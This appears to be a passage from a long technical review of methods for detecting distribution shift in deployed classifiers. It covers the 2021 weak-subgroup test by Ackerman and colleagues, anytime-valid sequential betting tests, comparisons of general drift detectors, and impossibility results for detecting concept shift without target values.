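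A hospital that plans exactly 52 checks can divide α by 52. Dividing again by 187 for the subgroups lowers the threshold to about 0.000005, and detecting growth from 10% to 11.75% then takes about 17,400 records in each dataset. If the monitoring has no planned end, the thresholds must keep shrinking so that their sum stays below α. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried a schedule that gives check i a threshold of 6α/(π²i²), which is about 0.00001 by the 52nd check. In their simulations, this correction gave much looser bounds than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

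### Tests that stay valid whenever the analyst stops

Methods of that kind often work like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the data has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or worse than fair, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the analyst can check the wealth after every record and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20.

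Suppose first that she knows the subgroup's old share is exactly 10% and wants to detect growth to 11.75%. Each new record multiplies the wealth by 0.1175/0.10 = 1.175 if it is in the subgroup and by 0.8825/0.90 ≈ 0.981 if it is not. If the share is still 10%, the average factor is exactly 1. If it has risen to 11.75%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0016 per record on average, so the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 1,850 new records.

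The analyst has only an estimate of the old share. Suppose the true share is 10%, but the reference sample shows 9.5%. A gambler who learns from the new data will profit from this difference even though nothing has changed, and the gambler's wealth will reach 20 after roughly 21,000 records plus the time needed to learn. In an ordinary one-time test, the analyst can include the uncertainty of the reference share in the standard error, but a sequential test has to account for it in every bet.

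An older approach avoids this by letting the reference sample grow. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a test that ranks each new record's score among all records seen so far and bets on the rank. The analyst can compute the score in any way that treats all records alike. If the order of the records carries no information, the probability that the wealth from these bets ever reaches 1/α is at most α. But after a shift, records of the new kind join the comparison set and soon look normal, which weakens the evidence.

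Several papers from 2026 keep the reference sample fixed instead. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), Liu, Prinster and Orabona describe a method by Shaer and colleagues that charges the gambler for uncertainty about the reference distribution. Let p be the fraction of reference scores at or below the new score, and let η, between −1 and 1, be the size and direction of the bet. Each record multiplies the wealth by

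1 + κ · ( η · (p − ½) − |η| · ε )

where κ is a scaling constant and ε is a margin for error in the reference distribution. A bet pays off only if the new scores differ from the reference by more than this margin. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α plus (1 − α) times the probability that the margin is too small.

To apply this to weak subgroups, the analyst could score each record by the number of weak subgroups it belongs to, breaking ties at random. But the margin can be larger than the change caused by a subgroup's growth. In the running example with one subgroup, growth from 10% to 11.75% raises the average p by only about 0.009. With 7,326 reference records and a 5% chance that the margin is too small, the simplest choice of the margin ε is about 0.016. Betting on the average rank would therefore lose money even though the subgroup had grown.

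Kuang and Xia avoid this charge in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026). The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the t-th new score falls into a given gap is exactly

(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t)

A gap that has already received new scores is probably wide, so it is more likely to receive the next one. The gambler bets against these exact probabilities, and the overall false alarm rate stays at or below α with no margin. The analyst may also give more weight to certain ranks, such as the highest, where members of weak subgroups would be. She must choose the weighting in advance.

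Kuang and Xia's method is most useful when reference data is scarce. In an experiment with corrupted photographs and only 30 reference images, it reached 80% detection after 23 new images, while the method by Shaer and colleagues took 3,757. The advantage was smaller with 1,000 reference values and simulated shifts in the average, where Kuang and Xia's method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations.

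However, it cannot make up for too little reference data. Kuang and Xia prove that when the reference size is fixed, a test that controls false alarms for every possible distribution is not in general guaranteed to detect a shift, even with unlimited new data. For example, with 100 reference values from a normal distribution and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, no such test at α = 0.05 can detect the shift more than about 64% of the time.

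Some monitors with a fixed reference have no proven guarantee on their false alarm rate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes one that repeatedly uses the same 500 reference scores. The researchers measured a false alarm rate of at most 1% on data without a shift, but acknowledge that they have not proved the condition that Ville's inequality requires. Their result is therefore evidence only for monitoring periods of the lengths they tested.

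### Late changes and tolerable false alarms

A change that comes after months of normal data is harder to detect quickly, because the gambler may have lost wealth by then. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among gamblers who start at different times, so that some of it is still intact when the change comes. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. They prove that no method can do better in general while keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below α. In their experiments, when a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods.

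An older criterion is the average time to a false alarm, which allows for a false alarm eventually. An analyst who can tolerate one false alarm every five years on average could run independent weekly tests at a threshold of 1/260, or about 0.004. For a classifier that will stay in use indefinitely, this may be more practical than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The analyst should state which guarantee she is using, because "a 5% false alarm rate" could mean a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm or an average of one every 20 weeks.

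### Which sequential tests need target values

The tests of subgroup shares and of ranks computed from inputs need no target values for D2, so an alarm means only that the inputs have changed. The same betting procedure also works with scores that include target values. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses scores based on inputs alone to detect input shift and scores that depend on the target value to detect concept shift.

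Including target values does not ensure that an alarm signals harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the approach with a growing reference, using a score that fell when the classifier did badly, and the test's wealth behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drift. The test could not detect a harmful shift that was present from the first record, because it had no normal data for comparison.

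Their own test compares error rates directly, so it does need target values, although these may arrive late. It computes an upper confidence bound U for the old error rate once, and a lower confidence bound L for the new error rate that stays valid however often the analyst updates it. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the probability of any false alarm is at most 5%. In the simulations, 1,000 reference records put U, the upper bound on the reference error rate, about 2.5 points above the observed rate. If the observed reference rate were 14.9%, with a similar margin and a tolerance of five points, an alarm would require L, the lower bound on the new error rate, to exceed 22.4%. A real rise to 21% would so go unreported no matter how much new data arrived, unless the analyst collected more reference records or lowered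 the tolerance.

The test can also handle data that keeps changing, by tracking the average error rate since monitoring began. This makes it slow to react to late failures. After 50 weeks at 14.9% and ten weeks at 30%, the average is only 17.4%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists several newer methods that track the current error rate instead. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also applies its method to rising error rates, and the expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises. This method too requires the target values, because it uses the error of each prediction.

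### Many subgroups and many weeks together

The betting approach also makes it simple to combine subgroups. The analyst runs one gambler per subgroup on the same stream of records and averages their wealth. An average of fair games is a fair game, even if the subgroups overlap, so she can raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. Kuang and Xia use the same property to combine tests for different kinds of change.

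With 187 subgroups, one gambler would need a wealth of about 3,740 to raise an alarm alone. In the simplified example with a known old share, that takes about 5,100 new records instead of 1,850. If many subgroups have grown, each gambler needs less wealth, and their evidence can be combined without assuming independence. The analyst can also give the more harmful subgroups more of the starting wealth.

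Finding out which subgroups have changed requires a further procedure. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), Dolin, Li and colleagues recommend procedures that limit the false discovery rate for hospitals that monitor many features, subgroups and metrics at once. This rate is the expected fraction of false alarms among the reported changes, as opposed to the probability of at least one false alarm. Limiting it is reasonable for a list of subgroups to investigate, where one wrong entry in twenty does little harm. It is less suitable for deciding whether to take a device out of service, because a single false alarm can interrupt care.

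## How well the test worked in the 2021 experiments

Ackerman and colleagues tried the one-time version of their method on three datasets, using a two-proportion test for each subgroup and Holm's correction. They created every change artificially, so they knew when a change was present. They show the detection rates only in graphs and describe the pattern in words.

| | Adult (census records) | Anuran (frog calls) | Mammography |
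|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 14,653 | 2,159 | 568 |
| Error rate | 14.9% | 1.9% | 41.5% |
| Mistakes in each half | 1,089 | about 20 | 118 |
| Weak subgroups, on average | 187 | 771 | 29 |
| Share of mistakes in at least one of them | 94% | 93% | 95% |

For each dataset, the researchers randomly split the records in half 50 times, using one half as D1 and the other as D2. Each split divided the mistakes evenly, so both halves started with the same error rate. FreaAI searched D1 for weak subgroups, and the researchers then altered D2 and tested whether the subgroups' shares had changed. The 50 splits all reuse the same records, so a detection rate over them is weaker evidence than a rate over 50 separate datasets.

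### Shuffling values within columns

The first experiment tested the more modest goal, detecting any change in the error-prone regions, with the two-sided test. The researchers drew a new sample from D2 at random with replacement, as large as D2 itself. They then picked some of the columns (features) and some of the rows (records) at random and shuffled the values within each chosen column. They did this in three ways:

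- **E1** uses the same rows for every chosen column but shuffles each column separately.
- **E2** uses the same rows and the same shuffle for every chosen column, so a person's age and weekly hours move to another record together.
- **E3** picks a new set of rows for each column and shuffles each column separately.

The researchers shuffled 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the rows and of the columns, and ran 25 comparisons for each combination (five splits with five new samples each). On Adult, the test detected the change more often as they shuffled more rows and columns. It detected E3 more often than E1 or E2 when they shuffled at least a quarter of the columns. On the mammography data, it detected E3 less often than on Adult, and the amount of shuffling made less difference. The frog results were similar to the mammography results.

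Most of this pattern follows from what a shuffle can do to a subgroup's share. Shuffling ages among people does not change how many of them are aged 33 to 64, so the share of a subgroup with a one-feature rule stays exactly the same. With a two-feature rule, the share can change, because the shuffle separates values that used to occur together. Let π be the share of records that meet both conditions, and let a and b be the shares that meet each one. Where the shuffle has separated the two values, a record meets both conditions with probability of about a · b. If the shuffle includes both columns and a fraction r of the rows, the expected new share is

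E1: (1 − r) · π + r · a · b

E2: π

E3: (1 − r)² · π + (1 − (1 − r)²) · a · b

In Adult, 58.3% of people are aged 33 to 64, and 20.6% are in that age range and work more than 40 hours a week. If 30% of all people work more than 40 hours (an invented figure), the product of the two shares, a · b, is 17.5%. Shuffling half the rows would then lower the subgroup's share from 20.6% to 19.0% under E1 and 18.3% under E3, but would not change it under E2. With 7,326 records in each half, z is about −2.4 for E1 and −3.6 for E3. Holm's procedure with 187 subgroups requires a z of about 3.6 in either direction, so only E3 comes close.

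When the shuffle includes every row, E1 and E3 are the same procedure. Ackerman and colleagues describe E3 as easier to detect at every row proportion, but any gap between the two at 100% must be due to chance. In E2, a two-feature subgroup changes only if the shuffle includes exactly one of its features. With 13 features, that applies to 38% of feature pairs when the shuffle includes either three or ten columns. When it includes all 13, whole records trade places and nothing changes, so the researchers left that case out.

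The mammography result may have arisen because the weak subgroups were defined by one-feature rules, as all of them are in the paper's summary of that dataset. Shuffling a feature's values cannot change the share of records that meet such a rule, so any detection would come from drawing the new sample, however many values the researchers shuffled. But they rebuilt the subgroups for this experiment after dropping 61 of the 130 features, many of which had nearly the same value in every record, so that shuffling them often changed nothing. They do not give the number of conditions in the new rules. The small differences they saw between E1, E2 and E3 could mean that some of the new rules used two features, or could be noise in 25 comparisons.

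This explanation does not fit the frog data, where 94% of the weak subgroups have two-feature rules. A likelier reason is that there was too little data. With 1,079 records in each half, the fall from 20.6% to 18.3% would give a z of only −1.4, while testing 771 subgroups requires a magnitude of about 4.0. The small sample must also have hurt detection on the mammography data, where each half has 284 images.

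A good score in this experiment is hard to define. The researchers shuffled randomly chosen rows and columns and counted every shuffle as drift, even when it did not affect the weak subgroups. A method meant to ignore changes outside those subgroups should miss some of these shuffles. Whether the detected shuffles were harmful is also unknown, because a shuffled census record does not describe a real person and so has no true income.

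### False alarms without any shuffling

The researchers also ran comparisons where they drew the new sample without shuffling anything. The test still reported drift more often than the chosen α. Ackerman and colleagues explain that drawing with replacement duplicates some records and drops others, which slightly changes the distribution. On average, about 37% of the records in D2 never appear in the new sample.

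A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. D2 already differs from the population by chance, and drawing from it again adds about the same amount of noise. For a subgroup with share p and N records in each half,

variance of the difference that the test assumes: p(1 − p) · (1/N + 1/N)

actual variance of the difference: p(1 − p) · (1/N + 2/N)

The actual variance is 1.5 times what the test assumes, so the standard deviation is 1.22 times as large. The usual threshold of 1.96 is then only 1.60 true standard deviations from zero, so a single two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 11% of the time, even though the subgroup's expected share has not changed.

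The inflation is worse at stricter thresholds. With 187 subgroups, each subgroup's false alarm rate rises about elevenfold, from 0.027% to 0.29%. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from 5% to 42%. The subgroups overlap, so the real figures are lower.

The extra noise is probably the main cause of the excess alarms. Another possible cause is that the researchers measured the old shares on the same records that FreaAI had searched, which can make unchanged subgroups seem to shrink. Comparing D1 with the untouched D2 would have isolated that problem. Ackerman and colleagues call this the true "no drift" comparison but report no results for it, so the method's false alarm rate on unchanged data remains unknown.

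### Raising the error rate by repeating mistakes

The second experiment tested the more ambitious goal, inferring a rise in the error rate. The researchers again drew a new sample from D2 with replacement, but drew the misclassified and the correctly classified records separately, choosing how many of each to include. They set these numbers by multiplying the odds of a mistake (mistakes divided by correct classifications) by 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 3, 5, 7.5 or 10. For four of the multipliers, this gives the following error rates:

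| Odds multiplied by | Adult | Anuran | Mammography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 1.9% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 3.7% | 58.7% |
| 5 | 46.6% | 8.8% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 16.2% | 87.7% |

Ackerman and colleagues created one new sample for each of the 50 splits at each multiplier, then ran the one-sided test for growth. The test detected growth in the frog data only at a much higher multiplier than in the other two datasets. They attribute this to the frog data's low starting error rate.

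Suppose a frog subgroup contains a third of the mistakes and 3% of the correctly classified calls. Multiplying the odds of a mistake by 5 raises the subgroup's share of all calls from 3.6% to 5.7%, which gives a z of about 2.3 with 1,079 records in each half. Multiplying the odds by 10 raises the share to 7.9% and z to about 4.3. With 771 subgroups, the one-sided threshold is about 3.8, so even this strongly error-prone subgroup would go undetected until the error rate had risen several times over. The small sample and the long list of subgroups therefore contribute to the result, along with the low error rate.

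This design keeps the mix of inputs fixed among the mistakes and among the correct classifications, which is one of the two rival assumptions about what growth means. Under this assumption, a rise in the error rate makes every truly weak subgroup grow on average, because such a subgroup contains a larger fraction of the mistakes than of the correct classifications. Growth was therefore almost guaranteed, and the experiment mainly measured whether there were enough records to detect it. For example, the Adult subgroup aged 33 to 64 contains 80% of the mistakes and 55% of the correctly classified people. Doubling the odds of a mistake raises the subgroup's share of the data from 58% to 61% and gives a z of about 3.4, just under the one-sided threshold of 3.5 for 187 subgroups. Tripling the odds gives a z of about 6.0, so this subgroup alone would make detection almost certain.

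The design makes detection harder in at least one respect. If error rates within subgroups stayed fixed instead, an error-prone subgroup would have to grow much more to cause the same rise in errors, and the test would detect that growth more easily. But the design excludes the cases where the method is most likely to fail, such as new mistakes in regions where the classifier used to do well.

Drawing the same mistakes repeatedly also creates less variety than the test assumes. At a multiplier of 10, a frog sample contains about 175 misclassified calls, but they are copies of about 20 distinct calls. Whether a subgroup grows then depends heavily on where those few calls fall. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that duplicating records is unrealistic and suggest generating new records with a neural network.

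### What the experiments left out

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, say that a monitor of this kind should raise an alarm when the inputs have changed and the classifier does worse, and stay silent when the inputs have changed but the classifier still does well. The 2021 experiments test only the first requirement, because no multiplier was below 1 and no experiment added records of a kind the classifier handles well. The results therefore indicate how often the test detects a rise in errors, but they are very weak evidence of how often its alarms are correct.

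None of the three datasets contained a natural shift, such as data from another hospital or a later year. The researchers also ran no general two-sample test for comparison. They concede that such a test could detect the repeated mistakes without using subgroups, but argue that it could not easily reveal whether the error rate had changed. The argument is fair, but they would need an experiment with harmless shifts to support it. They could also have run their own test on subgroups of similar size with ordinary error rates, because if those had raised alarms as often, the search for weak subgroups would have added little.

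Ackerman and colleagues did not release their code, which was part of a product under development, or the mammography data, which is proprietary. The Adult dataset and the frog recordings are public, so others could repeat most of the work with their own subgroup finder. Nobody appears to have published a replication in the more than five years since Ackerman and colleagues presented the paper in June 2021.

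The closest later studies address different problems. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) also finds subgroups automatically, but it tracks the classifier's performance within them, which requires target values. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) creates changes in random subgroups of different sizes and compares standard drift detectors on them. It runs 100 experiments for each size and leaves the data unchanged in half of them, so it measures false alarms as well as missed changes. Several of these detectors monitor the error rate, so they also need target values.

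### General detectors on natural shifts

Researchers have tested general detectors on natural shifts more thoroughly, and the results show what a weak-subgroup test would have to beat. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), for example, describes a model that recognizes tumors in tissue images and was given data from two outside sites. Both sites' images differed strongly from the original site's, but the model did substantially worse at only one site.

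In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues compare 15 detectors on 14 shifts for which they measured the change in accuracy. Seven shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and they count these as harmful. They count the other seven as harmless. Each detector examined batches of 128 new records, with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on unchanged data. Averaging their published rates over each group of seven gives:

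| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silent on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 94% | 17% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's internal features | 90% | 37% |
| A second classifier trained to tell old data from new | 89% | 9% |
| The model's average confidence in its predictions | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, which compares new internal features with the main patterns in old ones | 76% | 64% |
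| CALD, the researchers' own detector, with the TabICL model | 95% | 57% |

CALD briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new data while staying correct on the old data, which is easier when the two differ. CALD has the best balance in the table, but the researchers chose one of its settings for each dataset using data they knew was shifted. CALD's guarantee on false alarms does not cover these results. Surprisingly, simply tracking the model's confidence did as well as CALD on harmful shifts and much better than MMD on harmless ones.

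The word "harmless" also understates how serious some of these shifts are. The 4.8-point limit is the largest drop in accuracy that sampling noise could plausibly explain, not the largest drop a user would accept. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.8%, which counts as harmless although the number of mistakes nearly doubled. On a bank's marketing calls before and after the 2008 financial crash, the error rate rose from about 10% to 14%. This also counts as harmless, but most detectors raised an alarm almost every time, and a bank might well want them to.

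The amount of new data matters as much for general detectors as for subgroup tests. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the harder collection. Detectors from two open-source libraries generally found this shift more often in groups of 64 images than in groups of 16, although one, the Cramér–von Mises test, did well even with 16. Methods that judge each image separately were faster but much less accurate. To catch 95% of the shifted images, they would have flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones. Both shifts reduced accuracy, so this study, like the 2021 experiments, cannot show whether the detectors would also flag harmless shifts.

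General tests do sometimes track harm. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) reports about three years of results from a classifier that recognizes sentences about shopping. The classifier tended to do worse in months when MMD measured a larger difference from the development data. This is useful evidence from a system in real use, but it comes from a single stream of text. If the language and the classifier's accuracy both changed steadily over time, they would be correlated even if most of the changes in language did no harm.

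The weak-subgroup test has no published results on any of the 14 shifts. The easiest shift to start with would be the harmless one from men to women in Adult, where 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm every time. The one-sided subgroup test might do better, because subgroups defined by long working hours or large capital gains would probably shrink. But the 2021 rule reports drift if even one subgroup grows significantly, and at least one of the 187 subgroups may well be more common among women.

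A fair comparison would also need larger batches. With 7,326 reference records and 187 subgroups, a subgroup that makes up 10% of the reference data would have to make up about 19% of a batch of 128 before the increase was significant.

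## Changes that stay hidden without target values

In the 2021 experiments, every rise in the error rate came with a change in the inputs, but a classifier's error rate can also rise while its inputs stay the same.

Suppose one occupation accounts for 10% of the people in the census data and appears in no weak subgroup. Most of its members earn just under $50,000, so the classifier predicts a low income for them and is wrong about only 5%. Then a pay settlement lifts many of them over the line, and the classifier is wrong about 60%. The overall error rate rises by

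0.10 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 5.5 percentage points

from 14.9% to 20.4%. Ages, occupations and weekly hours have not changed, so every subgroup keeps its share. With fixed error rates, the subgroup in the running example would have to grow from 10% to about 35% of the data to add as many mistakes.

### Why no cleverer test would help

In one possible world, World A, nothing has changed since the reference data was collected. In another, World B, the pay settlement has happened. In both, the analyst has the same labeled reference dataset D1, and the new inputs come from the same distribution p(x).

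A test without target values can use D1, the classifier, the inputs of D2 and perhaps some random shuffling. Everything else it might use, such as subgroup shares, embeddings or the classifier's confidence, is calculated from these. Since they have the same distribution in both worlds, so does the result of the test:

probability of an alarm in World B = probability of an alarm in World A ≤ α

Any alarm in World A is a false alarm, so a test with a false alarm rate of 5% detects the change in World B at most 5% of the time, however many records D2 contains. A test that detected the change 80% of the time would also raise a false alarm in World A 80% of the time.

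The argument holds however harmful the shift is. With two classes, the correct answer in World B could be the opposite of the classifier's prediction for every input. The classifier would then always be wrong, but the probability of an alarm would still be at most 5%.

Even knowing how common each target value is in D2 may not reveal a change. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives an example in which two inputs swap weights in the formula for the target value, which might change from 3x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + 3x₂, plus noise. If the two inputs are independent and have the same distribution, the distribution of target values stays the same too. The paper can detect the swap only by training a second model on the new target values.

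### What the formal results assume

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a related result about estimating accuracy. They consider an analyst who knows the reference distribution, including target values, and the distribution of new inputs, both without sampling error. Even then, she can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if her assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible p(y | x). For a particular classifier, a weaker assumption can be enough, such as that its error rate is unchanged for each kind of input.

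Input shift is a sufficient assumption if every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the reference distribution. So is label shift, where only the class frequencies change. But Garg and colleagues show that no single method can be right in both cases. Their example uses a mixture of two normal distributions. Invented numbers can illustrate the problem.

Suppose a blood test's results are centered on 0 for healthy patients and on 2 for sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A program classifies everyone above 1 as sick. In the reference data, 10% of patients are sick, and the program's error rate is 16%. The new results look like an equal mixture of the two groups.

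- Under label shift, half the patients are now sick, and the error rate stays at 16%.
- Under input shift, high results are more common but mean the same as before. A patient with a result of 1.5 still has only a 23% chance of being sick, so the program raises many more false alarms and its error rate is 26%.

Garg and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that the two error rates differ for every classifier. If half the reference patients had been sick, this program would have an error rate of 16% under either assumption. Their conclusion still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose rates differ.

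Assuming input shift may still not be enough in practice, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. The paper is about learning a classifier for new data from labeled reference data and unlabeled new data, not about detecting a shift. In one example, roughly, 200 numbered points lie along a line. The reference records are on the odd points and all have the answer "no", while the new records are on the even points and all have the answer "yes". No input occurs in both datasets, so no input has changed its answer, and this technically counts as input shift. Any range of the line contains nearly the same share of each dataset. Yet a cutoff rule that is perfect on the reference data can be wrong about practically every new record.

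From examples like this, Ben-David and colleagues prove that learning under input shift can fail even when either the inputs in the two datasets are very similar or a simple rule does well on both datasets. In each case, for any learning method and any amount of data, the new answers can be assigned so that, with a probability of at least one half, the method's classifier is wrong at least half the time. In another pair of examples, the learner receives identical data, but re-weighting the reference records to match the new inputs removes nearly all the mistakes in one and makes nearly every prediction wrong in the other.

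The even-numbered points are a contrived example, since similar inputs usually have similar answers. The weak-subgroup method depends on this further assumption. A rule such as "age 33 to 64" treats everyone in the range as interchangeable, although the new people may have combinations of features that never occurred in D1. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add that even under very strong assumptions, the number of records needed for learning grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

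*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, by Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, gives an impossibility result for detecting concept shift *with* target values, though its title is easy to misread. For changes in the inputs alone, the paper says that a universal detector exists, one that works for every distribution given enough data. No universal detector exists for concept shift, because detecting it means testing whether the target values depend on time once the inputs are known, and no such test has useful power without further assumptions.

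Hinder and colleagues also prove that concept shift need not change the error rate. Suppose a dataset has six age groups of equal size, and the best cutoff rule predicts a high income for the three oldest. At first the rule is wrong only about the youngest group, and later it is wrong only about the oldest. The relation between age and income has changed for a third of the people, but the same cutoff is still best and its error rate is still one in six. Their general theorem covers any class of binary classifiers with a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For any set of more than 4(d + 1) distinct inputs, some concept shift leaves both the best classifier and its error rate unchanged. Conversely, a change in the inputs alone can make a different classifier the best one.

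When concept shift comes with a change in the inputs, as it often does, a label-free test may detect it. Hinder and colleagues built data streams in which the two coincided. ShapeDD, a detector that uses no target values, raised an average of 0.66 to 1.00 alarms at the one concept shift in each stream, depending on the dataset. It also raised an average of 2.1 to 3.6 alarms, out of a possible four, where only the inputs had changed. ShapeDD therefore detected changes but could not distinguish concept shift from a change in the inputs alone.

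### How common concept shift is

The best evidence comes from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), in which Liu, Wang and colleagues studied five real tabular datasets, three from the US census and two from traffic records. They trained classifiers in one place and tested them in others, covering 169 pairs of source and target, and also compared different years for one dataset. They then used Cai and colleagues' method to divide each drop in accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to concept shift.

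These are the examples they report in detail. The last one is artificial, because they found too little natural input shift and had to create some by changing the mix of ages:

| Prediction task | From → to | Drop in accuracy (points) | Part due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
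| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Among pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of them and over 60% of the drop in 70%. The paper's introduction puts the share where concept shift was the main cause at 80%, without explaining the difference. The paper also describes the 169 pairs both as all the pairs in its seven main settings and as only those with a large drop, so it is unclear how often moving to a new place caused a large drop.

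These numbers are a reason to worry about moving a classifier to another region, but they are much weaker evidence about one that stays in place for years. The table has only one natural comparison over time, and it showed mostly input shift. One dataset is too little to conclude that this is typical, especially since prices and wages change over time as well as between places.

Liu, Wang and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer for images and text, where people usually assign the label by looking at the input itself, as when they label a photograph of a dog. By the same reasoning, concept shift should be less likely for a mammography classifier if its target value is a radiologist's reading of the image than if it is a diagnosis two years later, which depends on much that the image does not show.

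Missing features are a likely cause of concept shift in tables. If c is a feature that nobody recorded, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | x), summed over the values of c

The relation between x and y can therefore change when c becomes more or less common among people with the same x, even if p(y | x, c) is fixed. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added a feature for the ability to speak English, the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

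An analyst can make hidden changes visible by defining subgroups by features that the classifier may not use. For example, people who speak little English could form a subgroup, and she could track its share of D2 without knowing anyone's income. The mammography classifier in the 2021 paper likewise did not use the metadata that defined its weak subgroups. But the analyst has to guess beforehand which missing features matter.

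Later evidence adds little about how common concept shift is. A 2025 revision of the same study covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift is still the most common type. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 shifts between places, but they all come from the same three census tasks, and the paper tests a way to adapt classifiers to concept shift rather than measuring its frequency.

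Popular test data can also make concept shift seem rarer than it is. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the largest demographic group in Adult and four similar datasets, then applied them to the smallest. The classifiers did nearly as well as the best ones trained on the smallest group, which suggests that the relation between inputs and answers was similar in both groups. A drift method that does well on such comparisons has therefore been tested on little concept shift, the change that most often caused large drops in performance between places.

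### Inputs outside the reference range

A weak-subgroup test can also miss changes that are visible in the inputs, because the finder only detects subgroups with enough records in D1. In Ackerman and colleagues' example from Adult, the classifier errs more often among people with the largest capital losses, but they do not search for weak subgroups there because the records are too sparse.

If such people become common in D2, the test may even point in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of the records in D2 are of a kind that hardly occurred in D1 and that no rule selects, and the classifier gets half of them wrong. The overall error rate rises from 14.9% to 18.4%, but every weak subgroup becomes a smaller share of the data. The subgroup aged 33 to 64, for example, falls from 58.3% to 52.4%, which gives a z of about −7 with 7,326 records in each dataset. Only the two-sided test would detect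 a change, and a careless reader could take the shrinking subgroups as evidence of improvement.

Open-ended rules cause a different problem. A rule that selects everyone who works more than 40 hours a week also selects a person whose hours were mistyped as 400. The subgroup grows, but the error rate measured in D1 does not apply to its new members.

IBM researchers have another tool that addresses this blind spot, a density-based partition. It divides the input space into boxes according to how crowded they are in the reference data, rather than by looking for mistakes. Each box is defined by a simple rule, such as a range of ages combined with a set of occupations, and can be dense, sparse or empty. The analyst applies the boxes to D2 and counts the records that fall into sparse boxes, into empty boxes or outside the reference range. This requires no target values in either dataset.

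Some new records will fall into empty or out-of-range regions even if nothing has changed. For a feature with continuous values, the probability that a new record exceeds the highest of N1 reference values is 1/(N1 + 1). With 7,326 records in each dataset, each such feature will have about one new record above the reference maximum and one below the reference minimum. The analyst should therefore build the boxes on one part of D1 and count the records from a held-out part that fall into these regions. If 15 of 3,000 held-out records (0.5%) and 60 of 3,000 new ones (2%) do, z is about 5.2, which is strong evidence of a change.

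The boxes have to use few features, because even 13 yes/no features give 8,192 possible combinations. That is more than the number of records in half of the Adult data, so most boxes would be nearly or completely empty. A high count means that the old error rate is a poor guide to these records, because D1 contained too few like them to measure one. It does not show that the classifier is failing on them.

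### Changes inside a subgroup and outside all of them

A subgroup's share can stay the same while its members change. In the 10% subgroup whose two halves have error rates of 5% and 65%, suppose the members with the 65% error rate grow from half of the subgroup to four fifths. The subgroup's error rate then rises from 35% to 53%, and the overall rate rises by 1.8 points. The test does not detect this change because the subgroup's share is still 10%.

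This could happen when a clinic replaces its scanner and the same patients return with different images. If the subgroup's rule uses only age, the subgroup's share of the data will not reveal the change. A nested rule for the harder kind of input would reveal it, which is a reason to keep some nested rules even though they add tests. The analyst can also run a general two-sample test on the inputs within each large subgroup. Neither approach would detect concept shift inside the subgroup.

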